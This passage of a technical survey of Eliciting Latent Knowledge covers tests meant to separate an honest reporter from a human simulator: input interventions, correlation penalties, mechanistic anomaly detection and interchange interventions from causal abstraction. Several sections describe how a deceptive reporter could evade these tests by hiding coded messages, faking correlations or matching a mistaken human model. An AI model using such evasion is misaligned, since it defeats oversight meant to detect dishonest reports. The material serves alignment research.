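Instead of changing the internal variables, the developer could search for a different input to the predictor, such as another sequence of actions, that leads the reporter to the desired answer. This doesn't make any new states available, since changing the internal variables can already produce every state that an input can. It may also require larger changes, and a reporter could still hide a message in the input, for example in details of the first part of the video that nobody would notice.

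Restricting the developer to changing inputs removes a clue that a human simulator could learn to use. If the developer changes a node directly, its value no longer follows from its parents. A reporter that can recompute the node from its parents can detect this mismatch and locate the intervention, even if nobody left a message. Changing an input instead leaves every internal variable consistent with those before it. But the test then needs an input that really would cause an undetectable theft, and the reporter's answers are the only evidence that a search has found one.

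### Using the test as an audit

A developer might train the reporter without the test, then use it only once, at the end, to reject reporters that fail. Training would then never directly reward a reporter for coding messages. But if training strongly favors human simulators, there may be no direct translator among the candidates, and the developer wouldn't learn from a failed test how to produce one. Rejecting reporters that fail also favors any that can read a coded message, though less strongly than training them to pass would.

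### A reporter that always looks in the same place

Demski anticipates the coded message in *ELK Thought Dump*, where the bad reporter mostly ignores the predictor but uses one section of it to keep notes on the interventions people have requested. Demski points out that this would look suspicious, because the reporter would read the same section for every question. An honest reporter should look in different places to answer questions about the diamond and the weather. Demski asks whether this difference could repair the proposal.

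A developer could compare which variables affect the reporter's answers to unrelated questions and penalize any overlap. This would catch the simplest note-keeping reporter, but a reporter could also spread its notes through the state or keep a separate copy for each group of questions. With the earlier figures, it could keep 24 copies of its message and still change only 984 variables, fewer than the 1,000 the direct translator needs.

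The penalty could also apply to honest reporters. If the predictor keeps its facts in a list, a direct translator may have to read the same index to answer any question. To tell the index from a set of notes, the developer would have to examine how the reporter uses the information it reads.

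## Tracing why a reporter's answers are consistent

People expect the world to follow certain patterns. A dropped object falls, and a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is probably still there after eleven. A reporter whose answers broke these patterns would soon look wrong, so the direct translator and the human simulator both give answers that fit them, but for different reasons. The translator's answers fit because the predictor's internal computation already keeps diamonds in place, and the translator reports what is in that computation. The simulator searches for a story that matches the video and contains the relationships people expect. It usually finds one because real videos show the patterns those relationships would produce.

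In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought this difference was probably their most exciting lead, although they admitted that the idea was vague.

### A correlation left by human inference

A reporter's answers sometimes contain evidence of the reason behind them. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

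Some of the vault's action sequences also have an innocuous-looking property, X. For instance, the vault might repeatedly access one location in memory, which corrupts nearby locations and so helps it tamper with the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. People can notice X but don't see its significance, so they still put tampering at 1%.

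Suppose that tampering and a successful defence are independent, and that the diamond looks safe whenever at least one of them happens. Given X, the probability that it looks safe is

- 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5% according to the predictor;
- 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% according to the human.

The human simulator takes the video from the predictor and everything else from the human. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence each have about a 50% chance of having happened, and that either alone would explain what they see. The probability that both happened is 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. Since the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of the episodes with X, the simulator reports both events in about 0.5% × 49.5% = 0.25% of them.

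Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for this last figure, which is the probability given that the diamond looks safe. Multiplying by the chance that it looks safe, as they do when calculating the simulator's 25% for tampering, gives 0.25%. The correction slightly strengthens their point.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Diamond is safe | 1% | 24.9% |
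| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |
| Both, as reported | 0.49% | 0.25% |

The simulator reports the two events together about 25 times less often than it would if they were independent. Under the same assumptions, the ratio of the last two rows for the simulator is always

P_H(looks safe | X) / P_AI(looks safe | X),

where P_H is the human's probability and P_AI the predictor's. Here it is 1.99 / 49.5, or about 0.04. If people overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the ratio would be above 1 and the simulator's answers would be positively correlated. A developer therefore has to find out which way people are wrong before deciding which correlation to penalize. One way is to run the predictor on many inputs with X and compare how often the diamond looks safe with how often people expect it to.

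The honest answers may be correlated too. If the vault has the resources to do only one of the two things, and people know this, the correlation coefficient is about −0.10 for the direct translator and −0.33 for the simulator. The penalty would then apply to both reporters, but more heavily to the simulator.

### Faking the correlation

A reporter can learn to remove this trace. It starts with the human simulator's beliefs and looks for a property X that is present in the scene and two other properties that human inference would make suspiciously correlated. It then shifts its answers to counter that correlation without changing what they imply about the video, and repeats this for enough such triples to lower its penalty.

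In the example, the reporter could say that tampering and a successful defence both happened in about 17% of the episodes where the diamond looks safe, instead of 0.5%, and divide the rest equally between tampering alone and a successful defence alone. Across all episodes with X, it would then report tampering in 29%, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.4%, as expected if the two were independent. This removes the correlation, but the reporter still says the diamond is safe 29 times as often as it really is.

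The reporter needs to know which way to shift its answers. Running a huge predictor many times to find out could take more computation than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human's Bayes net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the human's mistakes. Running that model a thousand times would take far less computation than running the predictor once.

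A reporter that overcorrects could even look more consistent than the direct translator. People's beliefs contain systematic errors, so a test based on them is unlikely to give the direct translator the lowest penalty. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would defeat the proposal. They also say that their cheating strategy is a rough sketch and would need checking against a precise version of the test.

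### What could count as a reason

The faking reporter passes the correlation test by calculating what the test checks for. A developer who could trace why a reporter's answers are consistent would find that the faking reporter's consistency comes from this calculation, while the direct translator's comes from a fact about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought this could make the reasons for consistency very hard to fake, since a strategy for seeming consistent usually depends on the reporter's beliefs about its training.

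In this proposal, a reason is a way to verify that a predictor and reporter are probably consistent. The crudest reason, "just because", consists of running the whole computation on many inputs and observing that the answers fit together. A much shorter reason is often enough. For example, if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", a large enough weight between them explains why the reporter's answers about the two times usually agree. The explanation may also need to include how strongly each neuron typically fires, which must itself be verified.

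Christiano and colleagues also sketch other forms a reason might take. It might be a chain of local relationships that together explain a larger one, just as matching up the intermediate steps of two programs can show that they compute the same function. This kind of matching has a formal counterpart in the theory of causal abstraction, but a reason need not take that form. It could instead be a fact about which variables are independent once others are known, or a relationship that holds on every input rather than just on typical ones.

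With any of these definitions, training could search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and base the regularizer's penalty, R, on that reason. The simplest R favours short reasons. The direct translator's consistency should follow from local facts about the predictor. Explaining the simulator's consistency requires explaining why the predicted videos have the patterns people expect, and then why human inference turns those patterns into a consistent story. A bigger predictor therefore lengthens both explanations, whereas under a plain complexity penalty it lengthens only the direct translator's description. The translator's explanation still may not be shorter, since translation may take many steps to explain.

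Another option is to prefer reasons that depend on the predictor over those that depend on the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to define this preference, because the two models may share parts and every explanation of an answer has to involve the reporter.

The option they considered perhaps the most principled philosophically treats the reason as evidence for a hypothesis, H: the predictor and the human are describing the same reality, and the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. By Bayes' rule,

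odds of H afterwards = odds of H before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter).

If H starts at odds of one to a million, a reason that is a thousand times more likely under H raises the odds only to one to a thousand. This likelihood ratio might be much larger for the direct translator, because a random way of reading the predictor's variables would almost never produce answers in which diamonds stay put and dropped objects fall. The ratio would be close to 1 for the human simulator, because it tries different stories until one fits, and so would produce consistent answers whether or not they matched anything in the predictor.

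### The normal reason for a picture

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) reports that the Alignment Research Center had shifted its work almost entirely to the study of reasons over the preceding year. The Center now looked for the reason the predictor forecasts a picture of a safe diamond, rather than the reason a reporter's answers are consistent. If the cause of the forecast is the same as in the training data, the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is "yes". This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, answers the question without a separately trained reporter.

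A picture of a safe diamond is a very specific prediction. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, different cameras have to show it from compatible angles, and it has to stay the same over time. The Center wants to explain why the predictor gets this right using only its weights and inputs, without appealing to its training on real videos. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

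Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The video looks the same, but this explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay where they were. The explanation fails even if the fake is a perfect copy. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

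In such an episode, the predictor arrives at its forecast in an unusual way, though the input may look ordinary. A strange input can still lead to a safe diamond in the normal way.

Real predictors will have many mechanisms that produce the same picture. They may also give tampering a small probability on training inputs even if it never happened there. The Center's proposed test therefore works as follows:

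1. Explain why the diamond often appears safe in the training data.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the effect due to tampering or other bad mechanisms.
3. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect.
4. For a new plan, find the part that explains the least of the safe appearance. If it leaves the appearance unexplained, reject the plan.

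Suppose that 95% of the effect in training comes from nobody trying to steal the diamond, 4.9% from an alarm that scares robbers away, and 0.1% from tampering. With ε = 1%, a partial explanation can leave out tampering but not the alarm. The test therefore accepts a plan that relies on the alarm and rejects one that relies on tampering. If the alarm accounted for only 0.5% of the effect, a partial explanation could leave it out too, and the test would reject both plans.

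The test depends on dividing an explanation into mechanisms, like the terms of a sum. If we could instead include or exclude individual episodes, some partial explanation would always leave out the new episode, and the test would reject everything.

### Good plans that work in new ways

The rejected alarm points to a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, any successful defence is a new reason for the diamond to look safe. The test would flag that defence just as it would flag tampering, even if the predictor understood the defence perfectly. That would rule out the defensive plans that made a powerful AI worth having.

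The Center's tentative repair uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the vault fights off a robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a robber fools each sensor separately, the normal readings have no such common cause. The Center would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and treat that point as representing the diamond's safety.

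The test considers only partial explanations that account for each sensor's reading in the new episode, and finds how little of the *agreement* between the sensors they can explain. An explanation of the successful defence has to include its effect on the diamond, and the training data already require a link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, so the explanation also covers the agreement. An explanation of the tampering can include its separate effects on the camera and the plate but leave out that it makes them agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the test flags the episode.

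The Center set this repair aside until it had a better idea of what an explanation is. Most of the experimental work has also lacked such an account. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag test data that differed substantially from the training data. The detectors separated the two very well on some tasks, but none worked well on every task. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group, developed methods meant to capture more of a model's mechanism. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently beat simpler methods that looked only at activations. Because these experiments tested practical substitutes for explanations, they leave open how well a real explanation would work, but they do show that using more information about mechanism does not by itself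 improve a method much.

### Two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even a perfect definition of "the normal reason" would be useless if no efficient procedure could detect that reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem with prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes and almost every composite number fails, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

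A predictor might rely on something like the Fermat test, where primes stand for safe diamonds and Carmichael numbers stand for tampering. If an AI searched for a number that passed the test and also had a property rare among primes but common among Carmichael numbers, it would tend to find a Carmichael number. The test couldn't distinguish that number from a prime, so in a sense the predictor would have no latent knowledge of the tampering.

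For numbers, the Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by also using smaller powers of a. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and −1 could give 1 when squared, so 561 must be composite. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found stronger ones, and the Center sees no obvious way to derive a stronger test from it automatically. Gradient descent might likewise find a good predictor without finding any way to tell its mechanisms apart.

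The Center had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knew how to distinguish efficiently. It found this only somewhat reassuring, because it could not say precisely what makes mechanisms distinct. The post's author guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

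If no test for tampering is available, the problem affects every proposal for training an honest reporter. A regularizer can give the direct translator the lowest loss, but gradient descent can't learn that translator if it needs the missing test, even with perfect labels. The Center would then need to use some other property of tampering, or make fooling the sensors harder than protecting the diamond.

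### Searching for the explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three parts: defining what counts as an explanation, finding one for the behaviour that matters, and checking whether a new case of the behaviour occurs for the reason the explanation gives. At the time, the Center expected significant progress on the first and last parts within six months. It considered finding explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this was feasible.

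The Alignment Research Center turned to heuristic explanations for the definition. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents these as a mathematical kind of explanation that could help verify a network's behaviour. A heuristic argument estimates what a computation will do from unproven assumptions, typically that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. If the pixels from two cameras were independent, the cameras would almost never show the same diamond. Pointing to a variable in the predictor that affects both cameras corrects this estimate, and so helps explain why they agree.

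Such an explanation need not make sense to a person. For a network with 175 billion parameters, the Center would accept an explanation of the same size. If explanations were never larger than the networks they explained, training might be able to search for both at once. But in the Game of Life, they can be larger. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of a pattern in the observations might involve a particular arrangement of 250 cells. The Center answers that an arrangement can matter to the predictions only if it appears often enough in the simulation. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation should then come across it too. The argument is plausible for simple cases, but the Center had no proof that it works in general.

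David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, doubts that such a search could be directed at the right regularities. A network contains far more of them than anyone can explain, so the search has to use its limited capacity on those that matter. The Center's idea was to score explanations by how much of the important behaviour they cover and build them up piece by piece with a fixed amount of compute. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi writes that allocating this capacity is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

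Checking new cases has turned out to be no easier. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's more recent personal account of the agenda, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional component that is "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. A developer who wanted to choose a reporter based on why its answers are consistent would therefore have no way to calculate the penalty R, even for a given reporter and predictor.

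The Center now concentrates on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, and aims to do at least as well as someone who runs the network on random inputs. Its rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, which excludes the "just because" reason. A human simulator can pass a thousand consistency checks, but under this rule those results are not evidence about episodes outside the checks.

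The researcher illustrates the rule with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks a million of them and finds an average score of 0.01. Ordinary sampling would estimate 0.01 for the full billion. The heuristic estimate starts at zero and treats the unchecked numbers as independent of the checked ones, so it rises only to about 0.00001. If the unchecked numbers do share a pattern, someone has to identify it before it can change the estimate.

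For a trained network, that pattern may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no one can learn anything practical from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights obscured its algorithm in this way, we could not learn the reasons for its answers from them either. The Center therefore hopes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this.

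## Matching interventions between a network and a causal model

One reason for consistency that Christiano and colleagues sketched was a step-by-step match between two computations. Causal abstraction defines this match precisely, and researchers can already measure it in real networks. In these terms, a truthful reporter matches the predictor's internal variables to the variables people use, so that changing a fact has the same consequences in both sets of variables. This only helps if the predictor has a causal model to match.

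### Must a capable predictor learn a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The agent makes a single decision, which can be a forecast, and receives a score. The theorem assumes that

- the decision does not affect the facts that determine the score;
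- no single decision is best whatever the probabilities of those facts;
- the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for instance by fixing it or reversing it.

The experimenter tells the agent what has changed, which only makes its task easier. In almost all environments, the best decisions under these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's expected score is always within δ of the best possible, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links.

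The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose an agent answers "safe" or "gone" about the diamond and scores 1 if it is right. We want to find the probability p that the diamond is gone if we send in a robber. We send in the robber with probability q and otherwise fix the diamond in place. The diamond is then gone with probability qp, so the best answer changes from "safe" to "gone" when qp = 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

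Next we keep the robber out with probability q and otherwise remove the diamond ourselves. If the agent now switches at q = 0.526, the diamond disappears only about 5% of the time without a robber. The rate with a robber is 80%, so the robber must be a cause of the loss. The full proof repeats this for every variable, starting with those that affect the score directly and working back. For an agent with δ = 0.05, the switch in the first experiment could come anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, which places p between 0.76 and 0.84.

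A predictor trained on one distribution of episodes need not meet the third assumption. Suppose a warning light and an open door appear together in most frames of the training video. The door may cause the light to come on, or the light may cause the door to open. A model with either causal direction can give the same probabilities for every combination of light and door, so the two models predict the training video equally well. Their predictions differ only if someone switches on the light by hand. The predictor can learn which model is right only if its data contain such an event or some other clue to the direction. Richens and Everitt make the same point about features and labels in ordinary supervised learning. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but not the full model.

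### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent succeeds at many goals in one environment, rather than adapting to new environments. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available. On sequences of up to n sub-goals, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

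Write P for the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001.

This proof also uses a switch in the agent's choice. The experimenter offers the agent two goals, both of which involve trying the same action n times. The first succeeds if the chosen outcome occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times. As r rises, an optimal agent switches to the first goal at the median number of occurrences. If the outcome has probability P = 0.3 and n = 100, the median is 30, so the switch gives P to within about 0.01. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed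 completely at some goals.

The goals must extend beyond the next step. A second theorem shows that if an agent optimizes only immediate outcomes, it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, because the same choices can be optimal under any probabilities. A predictor that only forecasts video does not pursue goals, though the theorem might apply to the SmartVault as a whole, including the search for plans. The requirement that the agent see every state is harder to meet. The diamond's true location matters to ELK because the camera may not show it, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in a partly hidden environment must learn about hidden variables.

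### Why having a model does not make it readable

Both theorems show that an experimenter could calculate a model from the agent's choices, but not where the model is in the agent's activations or whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and Everitt's method also needs a list of the relevant variables, the rule for scoring decisions and a way to find out how the agent would act if someone changed those variables. People could not supply that list for a theft that uses physics nobody understands.

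The experimenter also needs to know the agent's utility function, which Friedl and colleagues point out the theorem takes as given. Suppose that the agent in the robber example tries to match what people believe, and that people miss a quarter of thefts. They believe the diamond is gone in 60% of the episodes with a robber, so the agent switches at q = 0.833. An experimenter who assumes the agent is trying to be right would conclude that p = 0.6. The calculation would recover people's mistaken belief, even though the agent may have worked out the correct figure.

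One could avoid relying on the agent's choices by changing its internal representation of some fact and checking whether its behaviour changes as if the fact were different. Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistency to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, since behaving consistently under these changes already amounts to having a causal model. The objection is weaker when the experimenter measures consistency with a test that the network can fail.

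### What causal abstraction requires

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define when a network implements a simpler causal model. They leave out probability because neural networks are deterministic. If a predictor draws random numbers, we can treat them as extra inputs.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the simpler model H, for high-level. An alignment has two parts. For each variable X in H, it names a set of the network's variables, Π_X, and a function, τ_X, that converts their values into a value of X. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets network variables I to values i,

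τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)).

This has the same form as Demski's condition on translations: changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the change in the simpler model.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the theory to neural networks, where researchers usually test it with interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a model on two inputs, the base and the source. It then reruns the model on the base with one internal variable set to the value it had for the source.

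For example, suppose the simple model computes (x + y) + z, with S = x + y as its intermediate variable. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3 and an output of 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives S = 9 and an output of 15. Copying S from the source into the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a group of neurons in a network represents S, copying their values in the same way should also make the network output 12.

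A single correct result is weak evidence. Neurons that represent y + z would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. A second source input, (4, 5, 10), separates the two:

| What the copied neurons represent | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

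Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of ordered pairs of base b and source s for which the network and the simple model agree after the swap. With N possible inputs, it is

(1/N²) · Σ over all b and s of 1[output of H after the swap = output of L after the swap],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs because there are too many to check. If the accuracy is 100% over all pairs, H is an abstraction of the network for the variable they tested.

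### Training a network to pass

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn the test into a training objective called interchange intervention training. The simple model supplies the correct output for each swap, and training adjusts the network to produce it:

L_int = Σ over b and s of Loss(output of H after the swap, output of L after the swap).

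A developer can add this to the ordinary task loss as a regularizer, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) does:

total loss = task loss + λ · L_int.

If L_int is zero over all pairs, H is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The converse doesn't hold, since a network can output the right answer after every swap while assigning it a probability below 1.

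Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "A and B". With inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. Now take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and copy h₁, which should represent A. Both facts are now true, but the neurons add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network answers "false". It fails on six of the 32 possible swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update on one such swap raises this to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

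The first larger experiment used a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit indicates which other corner holds the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training data left out certain digits in each of those three corners, to test whether the network had learned the general rule. The simple model recognises the four digits and follows the pointer. The researchers aligned each digit with the part of an early layer directly above it and compared several ways of training an image network:

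| Training method | Correct answers, training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Also predict each digit from its aligned neurons | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Add images made by swapping corners | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange, including swaps between different corners | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
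| Interchange, same corner only | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Interchange training helped greatly, but only when the swaps could move a digit's representation from one corner to another. Such swaps assume that all four corners represent digits in the same way. Without this assumption, the network passed 99.47% of interchange tests on the training data but only 16.88% on the test data. A reporter could likewise pass such a test on episodes people understand and fail it on others.

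In the second experiment, a network followed written commands to move around a grid. The simple model identified the target from the command and calculated the horizontal and vertical distance to it. Interchange training raised the share of exactly correct action sequences from 41.67% to 65.65% for unfamiliar combinations involving size. For new directions, it raised the share only from 0% to 0.26%, but combining it with training to predict the intermediate values raised the share to 14.72%.

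In the third experiment, the researchers trained the language model BERT to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The intermediate variable was the relation between two matching phrases. Interchange training brought both ordinary and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the researchers aligned that variable with the sixth layer or later. Adding artificial examples also produced perfect answers, but left interchange accuracy very low. The interchange test thus detected a difference in internal structure between two networks that gave equally good answers.

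### Searching for the alignment

Interchange training changes the network to fit an alignment chosen in advance. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different mappings between the causal graph and the network can give different results. For ELK, it is more useful to keep the predictor fixed and look for an alignment that fits it.

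Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, do this with distributed alignment search. It allows a variable to be spread over many neurons, and one neuron to contribute to several variables:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. Apply a rotation, R, to a group of activations in each run.
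3. Replace some coordinates of the rotated base activations with those from the source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
5. Compare its output with the simple model's, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

A two-neuron network for "A and B" shows why the rotation matters. The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, so that h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B and h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate, which combines both neurons, is exactly A. Copying that coordinate and restoring the rotation gives a total of 1.88 and the right answer.

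*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many coordinates each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form as an invertible function that divides the activations into one part for each variable and a remainder that doesn't affect behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on two tasks and found alignments with 100% interchange accuracy on both. In the first, a small network received four items, w, x, y and z, and judged whether "w = x" and "y = z" had the same truth value. Its internal variables represented the two equalities, and the researchers could not break these representations down into representations of the four items.

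The second task was also to decide whether one sentence implies another, but the two sentences differed in only one word. The variable in the simple model was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Despite the perfect score, the aligned activations held the identities of the two words. Copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them, so the swap has the right effect even if the network has not yet computed that relation. A perfect score therefore shows that the copied activations are enough to determine a variable, but not that the network has already computed it.

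### The reporter as an alignment map

In the SmartVault, L is the predictor, H is a person's causal model of the vault, and the reporter, r, supplies the function τ. For a question about the diamond's location, r converts part of the latent state into a value such as "in the room". The developer also needs to know which part it reads, so that swaps can target that part. The reporter then has to satisfy

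r(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{r(I←i)}(r(x))

for every input and every intervention the developer wants to test. Changing the predictor's record of the diamond and then asking the reporter what follows should give the same answers as changing the diamond in the human's model.

A developer could take a quiet night as the base and an open robbery as the source, and copy over only the variables for the diamond's location. The human's model then implies an empty pedestal and no robber, because the variable for whether a robber came is unchanged. A direct translator can pass if the predictor stores the two facts separately. A plain human simulator gets both facts from the video, and copying the source's video also copies the robber. This test uses values from a real episode instead of searching for the smallest edit that changes an answer, as Demski's test does, so there is no opportunity to write a coded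 message into the state.

This would be a demanding test if people had a correct model to compare the network with. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers in the experiments above knew the right algorithm because they had designed the tasks. But people's model of the vault is wrong in exactly the cases where they need the reporter.

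A small example shows how this can favour the wrong reporter. Let D mean that the diamond is in the room and S that a robber has put up a false screen, which people can see being raised. Let M mean that the vault has corrupted the camera's memory in a way people don't know about. The picture shows a diamond under these conditions:

- in the predictor, if D or S or M is true;
- in the human's model, if D or S is true.

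The honest reporter says "the diamond is in the room" exactly when D is true, while a dishonest one says it whenever D or M is true. If M never occurs in training, both reporters get every label right and have an interchange accuracy of 100%, so the test can't distinguish them.

Now suppose some episodes include M, perhaps because people can't recognise and remove them. In a base episode with M but no screen, we set the honest reporter's variable D to "gone". The human's model then predicts an empty pedestal, but the predictor still shows a diamond because of M, so the honest reporter fails. The dishonest reporter's variable is "D or M". Whatever value we copy into it, the predictor shows a diamond exactly when that variable or S is true. The human's model predicts the same, so the dishonest reporter passes.

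If M is present in 20% of episodes, the screen in 10% and the diamond is gone in 50%, all independently, then the honest reporter fails when we swap its diamond variable in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9% of pairs:

| Reporter says "in the room" when | Interchange accuracy without M | Interchange accuracy with M in 20% of episodes | Answer after a theft hidden by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true | 100% | 91% | Gone |
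| D or M is true | 100% | 100% | In the room |

The regularizer therefore favours the dishonest reporter as soon as the human's mistakes affect the test. In the two theorems of Friedl and colleagues, the honest and dishonest reporters likewise tie when there are no mistakes, and the dishonest reporter wins when there are. Their formal setting even assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic.

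### Using only the trusted parts

Interchange tests can examine one variable at a time, so a developer could compare only the parts of the human's model that seem reliable. For example, people may be confident that the pressure plate under the diamond reads zero whenever the diamond is gone. The dishonest reporter then fails, because when M hides a theft, the reporter says that the diamond is there while the predictor's plate reads zero. If M also corrupts the plate's reading, the reporter passes again. The developer would then need another trusted sensor and would be back to adding sensors endlessly, which Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid.

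The human's model could also include a variable for "some other cause" that the human doesn't know about, so that the picture shows a diamond if D, S or this other cause is present. The honest reporter can then score 100% by matching the new variable to M, but the dishonest reporter also scores 100% by saying that no other cause is ever present. The extra variable removes the penalty for honesty, but the two reporters tie because more than one alignment can fit the same predictor.

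Interchange intervention training instead trains the predictor itself to follow the human's model. In the example, the predictor would then have to predict an empty pedestal whenever the diamond is gone and there is no screen, even when it could have learned that M would show a diamond. If λ is large enough to enforce this, the predictor gives wrong forecasts in those episodes, and it becomes easier to interpret because it has lost the knowledge that the developer wanted to elicit.

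## Why the causal structure of a network is not unique

An honest and a dishonest reporter can both match the same predictor, even when everyone agrees on what the predictor computes. This is partly because "causal structure" can refer to different things. Every proposal so far relies on causes coming before effects, but they don't all get that order from the same source.

### Three kinds of order

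Three orders are easy to confuse:

- the order of events in the world, where a robber arrives and then casts a shadow;
- the arrows in the predictor's model of the world, which record what it treats as a cause of what;
- the order in which the network computes its values.

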